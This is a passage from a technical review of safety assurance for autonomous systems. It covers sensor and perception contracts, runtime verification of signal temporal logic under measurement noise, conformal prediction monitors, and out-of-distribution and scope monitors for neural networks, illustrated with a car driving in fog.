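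The researchers could therefore prove that the distance was accurate whenever the radar and laser were both within their stated conditions. This covered 35% of the cases in their model, so they simulated only the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Eight hours of simulation without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the new method exceeded within 15 minutes.

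That improvement depends on the manufacturers' promises, which the researchers assumed were true. They also assumed, without testing this, that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. By the addition rule, that assumption accounts for one percentage point of the remaining 5.41%. The sensors were simple models that added errors to the true distance.

Each probability also comes with a level of confidence. Vin and colleagues multiply these levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% together. Multiplying them requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, though the failures don't have to be. The evidence must also refer to the same mix of conditions, so a supplier's failure rate for summer driving can't be added to a planner's failure rate for winter.

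In a second example, a simulated drone flew along a wall using satellite positioning and a camera-based estimator. The guaranteed conditions covered 53% of cases, and the bound after eight hours rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The researchers spent significant time writing the proofs for the brake by hand in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For the drone, an AI coding tool wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who writes them, so this probably makes the method much faster to use, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the assumptions are true.

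### Contracts for learned perception

Nobody can derive a neural network's error from its design, so no manufacturer can supply the kind of datasheet that a laser sensor has. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still favours contracts for systems that use neural networks, on the grounds that an accurate model of the whole system is generally too complex to build and verify. Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and colleagues developed perception contracts, which are derived from data, to serve as the missing datasheet.

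A perception contract M gives a set of possible outputs for every true state x, so the permitted error can vary with the state. For a visibility sensor with a 15% error, M(v) would run from 0.85v to 1.15v, which allows 30 m at a true 200 m but only 15 m at 100 m. M has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every permitted state and environment, the component's output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe if perception returns any value in M(x).

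A very wide M is easy to conform to, but the controller may not tolerate errors that large. If no M meets both conditions, the engineers have to improve the system or restrict where it operates.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, tested the idea on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and geometry gives the aircraft's position. The lighting varied in brightness and sun angle. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and calculates every path the aircraft could take under it. If some paths leave the safe approach corridor, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards lighting conditions with large errors and tries again.

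For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a safe range of lighting after 12 rounds. The contract covered 92.4% of 40,000 samples, against a target of 90%. All 30 test landings inside this range were safe, while eight of the 10 outside it were unsafe. The range was in effect an ODD for lighting, but one that separate limits on each variable could not describe. It excluded some cases of normal brightness where glare hid the runway, and included some dim ones where the sun made up for the lack of light. In another experiment, a simulated drone flew through gates in varying fog and light. All 20 flights inside the derived range were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

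The safety proof requires every position estimate to meet the contract, but in the 30 safe landings about 1.4% of the estimates, or roughly 14 per landing, did not. These errors did no harm, which suggests that the controller can tolerate some violations, but the proof doesn't cover them. Thirty landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. The results hold only if the images in service resemble the samples.

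A running system has the sensor's output but not the true state, so it can't look up M(x). It has to invert the contract to find which states could have produced that output. With the 15% sensor, a reading of 215 m could come from any true visibility between 187 and 253 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a model to give an error bound for each perceived value, which the controller can allow for.

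Miao, Darir and Mitra used this approach for simulated cruise control in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). Their program estimates the set of possible states and gives the controller the riskiest one, so the car in our example would plan for 187 m. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the learned perception, the 45 combinations with fog and rain ended in a collision or a car leaving its lane. The correction prevented 33 of these failures, and the journeys took only 2.8% longer on average.

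In the other 12 cases, the true state was sometimes missing from the estimated set. As with the dirty lens, an assumption was false and no component detected it. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the published results, nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller had none. The same imperfect bound can evidently be harmless with one controller and dangerous with another, so engineers should not reuse a conformance target from a different design.

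### Guarantees that change while the system runs

A single contract has to cover the worst conditions it allows. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, instead contain several guarantees prepared in advance, each with its own conditions. Schneider and Trapp developed them for systems that connect to one another in service and so can't be certified as a fixed whole. *WAP* (2021) describes ConSerts as a step towards "digital dependability identities". According to the paper, safety experts or authorised bodies check the argument for a ConSert before issuing it, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The running system then determines which guarantee applies.

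The conditions can be demands, which other systems have to fulfil with guarantees of their own, or runtime evidence, which the system collects for itself. A certificate for the visibility sensor might look like this:

| Runtime evidence | Sensor's guarantee at a true 200 m | Monitor raises an alarm below |
|---|---|---|
| Lens check passed, no snow | Error of at most 30 m | 230 m |
| Lens check passed, snow possible | Error of at most 60 m | 260 m |
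| Lens check failed or unavailable | None | Always |

The car can use the 230 m threshold in ordinary fog without relying on it in snow. When the lens check fails, the sensor withdraws its guarantee, so the failure is no longer silent. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* describes the same procedure for factory machines. When machines form a group, software first combines their certificates to check whether they can operate together safely. Monitors then collect the evidence and the other machines' guarantees before each machine gives its own guarantee.

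A certificate can switch only between situations that its developers foresaw, and it is only as reliable as the snow detector and lens check that supply its evidence. The planner also needs a safe response if it loses a guarantee while the car is moving.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend the idea to learned components by keeping a separate probabilistic guarantee for each situation and updating it with data from operation. They tried it on an object detector and a large set of driving images:

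| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

A planner that used the overall figure would treat the detector as finding 65% of people in fog. The estimate for fog is uncertain because it is based on 22 people, and the method records that uncertainty with the estimate.

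The method also requires each result to be matched to a situation. If the system assigns an 80% probability to fog, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog, and the remaining 0.2 goes to other conditions. Assigning results to the wrong situation distorts the estimate more when data are scarce. If 22 results from clear days, 14 of them successful, were wrongly placed in the foggy group, the estimated success rate in fog would rise from 25% to 43%. Herd and colleagues have so far applied the method only to single components, and leave chains like the one from sensor to planner for future work.

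### Do contracts only move the uncertainty?

A contract doesn't make an uncertain condition more certain. The proof for the visibility chain is correct, but its conclusion that the car is safe in fog rests on the assumption that the lens is clean, which can't be established mathematically. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) makes explicit that a guarantee proved for a model applies to the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true.

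Their survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance suggests that researchers often leave out the assumptions that matter most here. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet only 8.5% of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. The papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even for systems that contained them. The survey covers only research papers, so industrial specifications may be better or worse.

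Defenders can reply that engineers can use contracts to decide where to put their monitors. The visibility chain started with three assumptions, and after composition only one remained that no component guaranteed. Based on the probabilities, this assumption could account for most of the risk. Without the contracts, the company might have spent its money on a better planner, which could have removed at most 0.1 of the 0.71 percentage points.

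This reply is good but incomplete, because some assumptions can't be monitored directly. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) found this even for ordinary software. The program could check only the assumptions in its own code, which differed from those in the contract, so it could miss some violations. A lens check has the same weakness. If it measures reflected light, for example, a thin film of oil could distort the reading without reflecting enough light to trigger the check. Conformance is even harder to monitor, because checking whether the true state lies in the estimated set requires knowing the true state.

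The reply also works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. In the earlier example of patchy fog, a sensor with a clean lens would correctly measure the clear air around the car and miss the fog bank ahead. The sensor's contract doesn't account for this, and the proof doesn't reveal the omission because the sensor's guarantee is one of its premises. Engineers are more likely to notice the problem if they define each variable precisely. The planner needs v to mean visibility along the road ahead, and a supplier whose sensor samples only the air beside the car should refuse to guarantee that.

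## How does a running system check its conditions through noisy measurements?

A contract can require an alarm whenever visibility is below 200 m, but the monitor receives only a stream of readings and must determine from them, as each arrives, whether the condition still holds. Computer scientists use the term runtime verification for comparing what a system is doing now with a formal statement of what it should do. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) explains that tests before release are not enough because a system that is safe in 99% of runs may be unsafe in the current one. A monitor can look for signs of this while the system runs.

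### A condition over time

A car that handed over control at every wisp of fog would be of little use. Suppose the manufacturer therefore allows short dips, as long as visibility never stays below 200 m for more than 5 s. Engineers can write this condition in signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, and its temporal operators state when those comparisons have to hold. The main operators are "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), and each can have a time limit. The car's condition is

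G F[0,5] (visibility ≥ 200)

In words, at every moment, visibility is at least 200 m at some point within the next 5 s.

This formula refers to the future, which the monitor can't observe. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a tool that rewrites the formula to refer only to the past and gives the verdict for each moment once the time limit has expired, here 5 s later. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) instead describes how to calculate a range of possible results from the incomplete record. The range narrows as readings arrive.

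### Robustness

STL can also measure how far a condition is from failing, which is called its robustness value. For "visibility ≥ 200", this is visibility minus 200. An "always" condition takes the smallest value in its period, because a single failure breaks it, and an "eventually" condition takes the largest, because a single success satisfies it. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a controller whose output must not exceed 1.1. One run has a robustness of +0.048 because its output came within 0.048 of the limit, and another has −0.198 because its output exceeded the limit by as much as 0.198.

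Suppose the car's sensor takes one reading per second:

| Time, s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, m | 221 | 196 | 188 | 184 | 190 | 195 | 208 | 226 |

The record contains three complete 5 s windows, with highest readings of 221, 208 and 226 m. The middle window has the smallest margin above 200 m, so the robustness of the whole record is +8 m. The readings meet the condition, but the true visibility may not have. If the sensor reads 9 m too high, the highest true visibility at any reading from 1 to 6 s was 199 m, at 6 s, which is below the required 200 m.

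If every reading is wrong by at most 30 m, then the largest or smallest of them is also wrong by at most 30 m, so the robustness value has the same error bound as a single reading. A value of +30 m or more proves that the condition held at the times of the readings, and a value below −30 m proves that it did not. Values in between, including +8 m, are inconclusive.

The error bound can be larger when the condition combines several measurements. For example, if a speedometer reads 0.5 m/s too low at 30 m/s on a road with poor grip, the stopping margin (visibility minus stopping distance) looks about 6.5 m larger than it is. A robustness value can also be hard to interpret if it combines different units. In a condition on visibility and rain, a rain margin of 3 mm/h counts as smaller than a visibility margin of 8 m, even though the car could reach either limit first.

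### Intervals and the dependency problem

A monitor can replace each reading with an interval of possible true values and calculate with the intervals. The error bound can then vary, for example from 30 m in fog to 60 m in snow. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to air pollution in Lombardy, where more than 80 stations measure nitrogen dioxide every hour. The region has to act if the level exceeds 400 µg/m³ for more than three hours, a condition with the same form as the car's. The monitor outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown", and can revise its output when a delayed measurement arrives.

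Interval arithmetic treats every interval as independent, even when two of them describe the same unknown. If x lies between −10 and 10, then x − x is always 0. But a program that subtracts the intervals gets

[−10, 10] − [−10, 10] = [−20, 20]

because it combines the largest value of the first x with the smallest value of the second. This is called the dependency problem. The box in the earlier comparison of shapes lost track of the sensor's offset for the same reason. The resulting intervals are still safe, since they contain the true value, but they can be so wide that the monitor hardly ever reaches a verdict.

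### Which histories fit the readings?

Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid the problem by considering whole histories instead of single moments. They separate the error into an offset and a random error, following an ISO standard on measurement accuracy. A possible history of the true visibility v is consistent with the readings r if

there is one offset d in [−10, 10] such that, at every time t, there is an error eₜ in [−20, 20] with r(t) = v(t) + d + eₜ

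The numbers here are those of the car's sensor. As with the earlier sets of possible states, the monitor reaches a verdict only if all the consistent histories agree, and otherwise reports "inconclusive".

Suppose the manufacturer tests the car in a fog tunnel where visibility must stay between 180 and 220 m. The sensor reads 245 m at one moment and 155 m at another. Each reading could be off by up to 30 m, so either is consistent with a permitted visibility, and interval monitoring is inconclusive. But if visibility was at most 220 m when the sensor read 245 m, the reading was at least 25 m too high. Random error accounts for at most 20 m of that, so the offset must be at least +5 m. By the same argument, the reading of 155 m requires an offset of −5 m or lower. No single offset satisfies both requirements, so visibility must have left the permitted range at least once, although the monitor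 can't determine when.

The paper's example contains a mistake. The permitted range is 2 to 5, the readings are 5.7 and 2.6, and the offset and random error are each at most 0.5. Finkbeiner and colleagues conclude that at least one true value was outside the range, but true values of 5.0 and 2.4 with an offset of 0.2 would explain both readings. The conclusion would be correct if the lower limit were 3. The mistake doesn't affect the method, because a solver given these numbers would find true values that fit them.

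The method turns the readings, error bounds and condition into a set of formulas and uses a solver to check whether any history satisfies them all. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the method is exact, meaning that the monitor is never wrong and is inconclusive only when the readings fit both a history that meets the condition and one that violates it. The proof assumes that the error bounds are right. A reviewer of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* asked how engineers would know how much of the error is offset, and whether the approach would still be sound if they guessed. The published paper takes the sensor's data sheet as a guarantee, so every verdict is conditional on the sensor meeting it. This is reasonable for a laboratory instrument, but a car's sensor can drift as it ages. The fog tunnel verdict also depends on how the error is divided between offset and random error. If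 the whole 30 m could be random, the two readings would be inconclusive.

### RLola and the memory problem

A solver that considers the whole history has more work to do with each reading, which is a problem for a monitor that must run for hours on a small computer. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RLola, a language for monitors that calculate new streams of values from streams of sensor readings. RLola represents each source of error by a symbol, called a slack variable, that stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. A reading x that could be off by up to 10 in either direction becomes x + 10ε, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly 0 because both copies contain the same ε. A fixed offset gets one symbol for the whole run, while random error gets a new one at each reading.

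The main example is a warehouse robot that calculates its position by adding up its movements. Each distance measurement has an offset of up to 0.9 units and a random error of up to 0.1. If the robot moves 3 units to the right and 3 back, interval arithmetic adds the errors, so the calculated position could be off by up to 2 units. RLola cancels the offset, because a sensor that reads too long on the way out also reads too long on the way back. This leaves a random error of up to 0.2 units.

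The formula for the robot's position gains a new symbol with every movement, so it grows without limit. RLola can often shorten it. If two random errors always appear together in the same proportions, the monitor can replace 5ε₁ + 5ε₂ with 10ε without losing information, since both expressions range from −10 to 10. It then stores only how much error has accumulated. Finkbeiner and colleagues identify a class of specifications for which this always works, so memory use stays constant. These specifications mainly add and subtract readings in fixed proportions, and the robot's is one of them.

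Constant memory limits what a monitor can conclude, because a later reading can provide information about an earlier moment. In the fog tunnel, the reading of 245 m limits the offset only if visibility was acceptable at that time, and the monitor needs to keep this relationship until it reads 155 m. In general, it would have to keep the formulas for every past moment. RLola's online monitor discards them and evaluates each moment separately.

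### A run that passes moment by moment

The online monitor must also produce a result immediately, so RLola replaces "inconclusive" with an overlap rule. The monitor raises an alarm only if more than 65% of the range of possible positions lies beyond a limit of the robot's working area, which extends from 1 to 5 units in each direction.

On its first move, the robot travels diagonally and the sensor reads 1.131 units. This reading puts the robot 0.80 units along each axis, with an error of up to 0.71, so its true position on each axis is between 0.09 and 1.51. About 64% of that range is below the limit of 1, slightly too little to trigger an alarm. The fifth point also passes, and the monitor accepts the run.

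An analysis of the whole record proves that the robot left its area, because it could have been inside at the first point or the fifth, but not both. For the first position to be at least 1, the robot must have travelled at least 1.414 units, so the sensor read at least 0.283 too low. Random error explains at most 0.1 of this, so the rest must come from the offset. But with an offset in that direction, the robot could not have been inside its area at the fifth point.

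The 65% rule is also lenient. For the visibility sensor, a reading of r means a true value between r − 30 and r + 30, and more than 65% of that range is below 200 m only if r is below 191 m. At a reading of 191 m, the normal model gives a 73% chance that the car is already outside its ODD, but the monitor would not flag it. Engineers can choose a lower percentage, and at 0% the rule becomes the 230 m guard band. The percentage would be the probability that the car is outside its ODD only if every value in the range were equally likely, which is rarely true of a sum of several errors.

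### When small errors decide a driving test

The same researchers tested RLola on data from a real car. European rules require emissions tests on the road, and a test drive counts only if it meets conditions on speed, distance and type of road. For example, the car must not exceed 145 km/h for more than 3% of its time on the motorway. The researchers started with a valid drive and varied the size of the measurement error and the share of readings it affected.

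With little noise, the online monitor usually gave the expected verdict. But many of the recorded speeds were close to 140 km/h, and a 3.6% error turns 140 into 145, so even small errors could make the monitor reject the drive. The same sensor would not have caused this problem for a driver who had stayed at 120 km/h.

An exact analysis of the full record of about 5,500 events might have resolved some of these cases, but the solver did not finish within an hour, so the researchers used the first 200 events for their timing tests. In the robot example, the solver's running time appeared to grow exponentially with the length of the record, while that of the online monitors grew in proportion to it. Finkbeiner and colleagues showed in 2022 that exact monitoring is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. They expected the hardest cases to be rare in practice, because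 those cases involve readings that carry no information, but the emissions test suggests that ordinary long records can also take too long to analyze.

A manufacturer could use both methods, running the fast monitor in the car and the solver afterwards on short recordings, such as the minute before a near miss. The solver could find exits that the fast monitor missed, though too late to help on that journey.

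### Missing readings

If one visibility reading is missing, the monitor can no longer prove that visibility was always at least 200 m. It can still prove the 5 s condition if it gets a reading of 230 m or more every 5 s, whatever happened in between.

Missing values do more damage when a monitor uses them in later calculations. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, give the example of a computer whose processor load, summed over the last three readings, must not exceed 15. The monitor updates the sum by adding the newest load and subtracting the one from three readings earlier. The first reading, x, is missing, but the engineers assume that it was between 1 and 5:

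| Reading | Load | Sum with intervals | Sum with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing | 1 to 5 | x |
| 2 | 4 | 5 to 9 | x + 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 to 14 | x + 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 to 20 | 16 |

At the fourth reading, x drops out of the sum, and the symbolic monitor detects that the limit has been broken. The interval monitor still cannot tell, because it subtracted x as if it were a different unknown. An engineer could fix this small example by adding up the last three loads afresh each time, but such fixes are harder to find in a long specification. When Kallwies and colleagues monitored heartbeats, interval methods could not recover after even a short gap in the data, whereas the symbolic monitor gave precise results again. They also prove that a symbolic monitor needs only constant memory if its specification contains only true-or-false values or only linear sums, but constant memory isn't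 always enough when the specification mixes the two.

Assumptions can cover longer gaps between measurements. If visibility changes by at most 1 m per second, as assumed earlier, a reading of 245 m is enough for the next 15 s even if the sensor fails. The assumption would not hold if the car entered a fog bank in that time.

An assumption can even decide the verdict without any readings. In another example from the 2022 paper by Finkbeiner and colleagues, a swinging quantity must be at least 0.2 at five successive moments, and the sensor measures it only at the first and last. Their solver proves in 9.4 milliseconds that the system broke the rule. But under their model of the swing, the last value is within 0.24 of the negative of the first, so the two can't both be 0.2 or more, whatever the sensor measures. If the model were wrong, the monitor would still raise an alarm, with no evidence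 from the sensor. Engineers should therefore record which assumptions each verdict depends on.

### Late readings

Data can also arrive late. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) divides the delay in the same way as measurement error, into a constant but unknown part (latency) and a part that varies from message to message (jitter).

In one example, event A has to happen within 10 ms, and event B must not happen within 20 ms. The monitor receives A's message at 17.3 ms and B's at 27.1 ms. A was on time only if its message took at least 7.3 ms, and B complied only if its message took less than 7.1 ms. Each delay consists of the same fixed latency plus some jitter, so the two delays can differ only by the jitter. If the jitter is less than 0.2 ms, the system must have broken at least one requirement, even if the latency is unknown.

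With jitter of up to 0.3 ms, the monitor can't always determine whether the system broke the rule, but it can report which latencies would make the answer certain. In this example, the system definitely broke the rule if the latency was below 7 ms or above 7.1 ms. Engineers can then measure the latency, which may be easier than building a faster connection.

For the car, a late reading is mainly a problem when conditions change quickly. In slowly thickening fog, a 2 s delay adds little to the sensor error, but the same delay means that a car entering a fog bank at 30 m/s travels another 60 m before the monitor can respond.

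### Predicting an exit

The methods described so far check conditions that have already occurred, but a car that needs several seconds to slow down also needs a forecast. A neural network can predict the next few seconds, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed. Lindemann and colleagues add a guarantee with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a safety margin for its next prediction.

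Suppose the engineers collect 99 calibration runs that the network did not see in training. For each run, they calculate the robustness of the predicted visibility and subtract the robustness of what actually happened. A result of +12 m means that the prediction was 12 m too optimistic. They then sort the 99 results. For K runs and an acceptable error rate δ, the margin C is the result in position

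p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, this is the 95th. Suppose its value is 18 m. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds 18 m is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore accept a prediction whose robustness is above 18 m. The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is or how its errors are distributed. A poor network will simply have a larger margin.

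Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter. The monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above an altitude of 750 m for the next 2 s. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, the prediction error was within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run the monitor accepted was safe. They then tested two controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane, with 200 calibration runs for each. The error was within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs for both controllers, and the monitor wrongly accepted one run.

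A second version of the method sets a separate margin for each future moment. This helps engineers see which part of a condition is likely to fail, but it divides the 5% among all the moments. In the F-16 test, which has 200 time steps, each moment gets 0.025%, so this version needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct version. The researchers didn't try the second version on the car because they had too few runs.

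### What the 95% covers

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Calibration runs recorded in summer and a new run in November don't meet this requirement.

Even when the requirement holds, the 95% is an average over all runs. If 5% of runs take place in fog, the prediction error could exceed its margin on every foggy run, and only on those runs, without violating the guarantee. The average also includes runs that the monitor rejects. If the monitor accepts only 10% of runs, half of those could be unsafe, because the method guarantees only that at most 5% of all runs are both accepted and unsafe. A company that wants a guarantee for fog has to calibrate on foggy runs alone, and one that wants a guarantee for accepted runs has to check how often the monitor accepts.

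The margin also covers only errors that appear in the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the system knows its past and present states exactly. If the engineers check the visibility forecasts against readings from the same sensor that feeds them, a sensor offset of +10 m raises the forecast and the reading equally and cancels when they subtract one from the other. The forecast could seem perfect while always being 10 m too high. To account for the offset, the engineers can use a separate reference instrument or add 10 m to the margin.

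### When service differs from calibration

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, which differs from real roads. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to cases where this difference is limited. One way to measure the difference is total variation, the largest gap between any event's probability in simulation and its probability on real roads. If this gap is at most ε, a margin that covers 95% of simulated runs covers at least 95% − ε of real ones. Engineers can therefore keep the original guarantee by choosing a larger margin.

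*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the altitude of an F-16. The random variation had a standard deviation of 3 ft in the calibration data and 3.5 ft in the test data. With ε set to 14.2 percentage points, the margin had to cover about 94% of the calibration runs to guarantee 80% coverage. In 50 repeated experiments, only the method with the larger margin reached the 80% target. The paper also extends the method to groups of drones.

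The method can't compensate for a large shift. A 95% guarantee allows only five percentage points of error, so it is impossible if ε is 5% or more. If fog occurs in 1% of the calibration runs and 10% of real journeys, ε is at least nine points, and no finite margin is enough without further information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know ε in advance. They treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious, which is reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on a guess. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a similar widening of the margins, and uses a safety override when the worst-case robustness becomes negative.

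Engineers who have some data from service can correct for how it differs from the calibration data instead of assuming the worst case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more common each kind of run is in service than in the calibration data, and weight the calibration results accordingly. They use this to learn STL rules from data, but the same weighting could help a monitor. As with the reweighted test results earlier, the calibration data must contain enough foggy runs. The network's errors in fog must also be the same in service as in the calibration data.

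Adaptive conformal inference updates the margin while the system runs, enlarging it after a miss and reducing it slightly after a success. This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when conditions change, but misses can still cluster in the first minutes of a fog bank. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) weights each miss by its severity, so the margin grows quickly after a dangerous error and stays small in normal operation, but the system still can't respond until the error has occurred.

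*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing the margin can itself cause a shift, because the system may behave differently and its future errors may no longer resemble those in the calibration data. A car that slows earlier because of a larger margin spends more time at low speed in fog, perhaps with other drivers braking behind it or overtaking. If the calibration runs contain little driving of this kind, the engineers need to record new runs with the new margin.

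## What can be done about conditions that no sensor measures?

The car can forecast visibility because it has a visibility sensor. It has no sensor for low sun reflecting off a wet road, or for a trailer whose shape was absent from its object detector's training data. Such conditions may show up only in the detector's input images or its mistakes, so engineers have to look for them there.

### Three regions that need not match

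Suppose the car's object detector is a neural network. Three sets of images then matter:

- The ODD contains the images that the camera could take in the specified conditions.
- The training distribution contains images like those the engineers used for training.
- The model scope contains the images on which the network is right.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write the scope of a model f as

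D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct one. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the mismatches with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The training settings the engineers chose may also prevent the network from learning a sign that is in the training images.

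Training data can also come from outside the ODD, and a network can be right about images unlike any it has seen. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures for a network that recognises animals and vehicles. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, as they increased the brightness. There is no obvious step at which the pictures stop resembling the training data. At the first step, a monitor that rejected the brightened pictures would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it was trained on, and a check for unfamiliar images should not reject those.

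### What a perfect detector would miss

Much research on monitoring is about detecting out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that these are the inputs a model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating a perfect detector on 27 test sets with two network designs. They had assembled the test sets themselves, so they knew which pictures came from outside the training distribution and could reject exactly those.

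When the outside pictures showed new kinds of object, the network could not classify them correctly, and the detector made no false rejections. It still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of these experiments, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. When the outside pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

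An alternative is to monitor the model scope by looking for signs of error. The monitor can't compare the network's output with the right answer, because a system that had the right answer wouldn't need the model. Instead, it may check whether the network's internal signals are unusual, whether its confidence is low, whether several versions of the network disagree, or whether a detected object jumps about between successive images. Guérin and colleagues found that it helps to exclude the network's mistakes from the data that define "normal". For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified.

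### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing monitors of any kind. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model. Availability cost is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor.

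In the general version, engineers score the future consequences of each answer, so missing a pedestrian in the road can count for more than missing one on the pavement. Safety gain can even be negative, for example if false alarms make a car brake sharply in traffic. When every error counts the same, the measures become simple shares of the test images:

- safety gain = wrong answers rejected ÷ all images
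- residual hazard = wrong answers accepted ÷ all images
- availability cost = right answers rejected ÷ all images

Like any failure rate, the results apply only to the model and the mix of conditions in the test.

### The runway experiment

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Mathieu Dario and colleagues, April 2026) used these measures to compare monitors for all three regions on the task of finding the runway in an image taken during landing. The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extended from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and up to 4° to either side. The ODD also limited the vertical angle and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

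Only 7,868 of the 12,212 original training images, or 64%, met the position and attitude limits. The researchers removed the rest, so their network learned only from images inside the cone. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some from outside the cone. The network was wrong on 20.2% of these images, meaning that it missed the runway, reported a false one or drew its outline too inaccurately.

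They added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It couldn't check the weather, because the dataset had no weather information.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
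- The scope monitor recorded the ranges of the network's internal signals during correct detections, and rejected detections whose signals fell outside them.

The last column of the table follows from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
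| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network was right about them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

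The results in the last column are less favourable. Rejecting images at random would also reduce residual hazard, because the system would use fewer of them. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 4.6%. Rejecting the same number at random would have given a gain of about 4.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. The out-of-distribution monitor did no better. Only the scope monitor clearly picked out errors: the system was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 20% of all images.

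The ODD monitor still has a use, because it keeps the network within the conditions for which its developers have evidence, and a regulator may require that. But on these images, being inside the cone barely predicted whether the network was right. The monitors were deliberately simple, though, so better ones could give a better trade-off.

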